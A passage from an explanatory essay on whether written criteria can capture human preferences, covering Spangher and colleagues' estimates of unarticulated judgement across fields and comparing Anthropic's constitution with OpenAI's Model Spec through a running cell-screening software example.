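A gap could appear just because the researchers had missed some good criteria. They therefore used four methods to search for criteria, including one that shows a language model examples of preferred and rejected texts and asks it what distinguishes them. They also estimated how much the undiscovered criteria could add, using a technique similar to one for estimating how many species a survey has missed. Suppose the last round of searching improved the predictions by G, and a share μ of the criteria it proposed were new. The criteria still missing should then add no more than

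G × μ / (1 − μ)

plus an allowance for rare but valuable ones. If the last round added one percentage point and a fifth of its proposals were new, for example, the limit would be 0.25 points plus the allowance. The estimate assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first. The researchers also tried to remove misleading clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a text, which can affect its votes without making it any better.

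Spangher and colleagues found gaps in every field. Written criteria, together with the programs, captured at least 85% of the predictable preferences in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in peer review, creative writing and humour. Peer review and creative writing had the largest gaps. The figure for humour is puzzling, because they elsewhere call humour highly articulable. Gaps also varied between tasks in the same field, from 8% to 26% in mathematics and from 8% to 28% in software. They tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement (a correlation of 0.46).

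Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out only some of the alternatives to tacit knowledge as an explanation for the gap. The people whose judgements they studied did not write the criteria, so an experienced editor might have been able to name something the language models missed. The scoring model may also have misapplied a good criterion. The trained model may have learned preferences that nobody would defend, such as reviewers' bias towards fashionable topics.

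Nobody has shown that moral judgements have a similar gap. A model trained on nurses' ratings of recorded conversations might predict better than any written list which doctors' manner the nurses would object to. But it might do this partly by learning that the nurses are harsher on doctors with foreign accents. A hospital couldn't defend a decision to a doctor by saying the model had predicted the nurses' disapproval. It would need to give a reason the doctor could challenge.

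Spangher and colleagues also found that as they gave written criteria more weight in a model of people's preferences, the model captured less of what the criteria left out. Similarly, if the cell project's team judged its software only by a rule about the size of a cell's nucleus, the software might keep scoring better while missing more of the other signs of disease that experienced pathologists notice.

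### Rules, examples and judgement

Written values have an important advantage over trained preferences because people can read them and object. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that when a rater prefers one chatbot answer to another, it is hard to tell which value lies behind the choice. But they also think the short principles some developers use are too vague. Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a list of principles it calls a constitution. The researchers asked an older model, Claude 2.1, to pick the most relevant principle for each of its replies to a parent whose son didn't want to take his Ritalin. For one reply, it picked a principle about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security", which gives little guidance on what to tell the parent.

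Edelman and colleagues make a similar criticism of constitutions and of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They argue that developers who write values as free text have to keep patching vague principles when those principles fail in new situations.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is much longer. It contains a few absolute rules, including one against helping anyone to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. On most other matters, Anthropic explains what Claude should consider and trusts it to weigh those considerations. Anthropic reasons that rules are more predictable and harder to argue around, but can't anticipate every situation. The constitution also uses examples to illustrate good judgement. For instance, Claude should explain how to reset the password to a bank account, but not to someone who says they want to steal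 their grandmother's money.

One passage deals with much the same problem as the threshold in the cell project. Anthropic asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm. Others are harmless enough to answer even if most senders have bad intentions. The passage describes these two extremes but gives no rule for weighing the cases in between, so how the model handles those depends on what it learned in training, including from examples that Anthropic's staff chose.

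OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on examples and often shows a better and a worse reply to the same message. Such pairs can convey a tone that would be hard to describe in a rule. But readers have to work out which difference between the replies matters, and two people may draw different lessons from the same pair.

The team on the cell project could combine these approaches too. It could forbid the software from hiding any result, and publish the threshold and the number of misses and false alarms it is likely to cause. It could also keep a file of doubtful cells with each engineer's verdict and reasons, including cases where they disagreed, and name the pathologist who decides when neither the rule nor the file settles a case. If an engineer later objects to how the software treats a new cell, the team can look up the cells she judged before and ask her whether the rule left something out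 or she has changed her mind.
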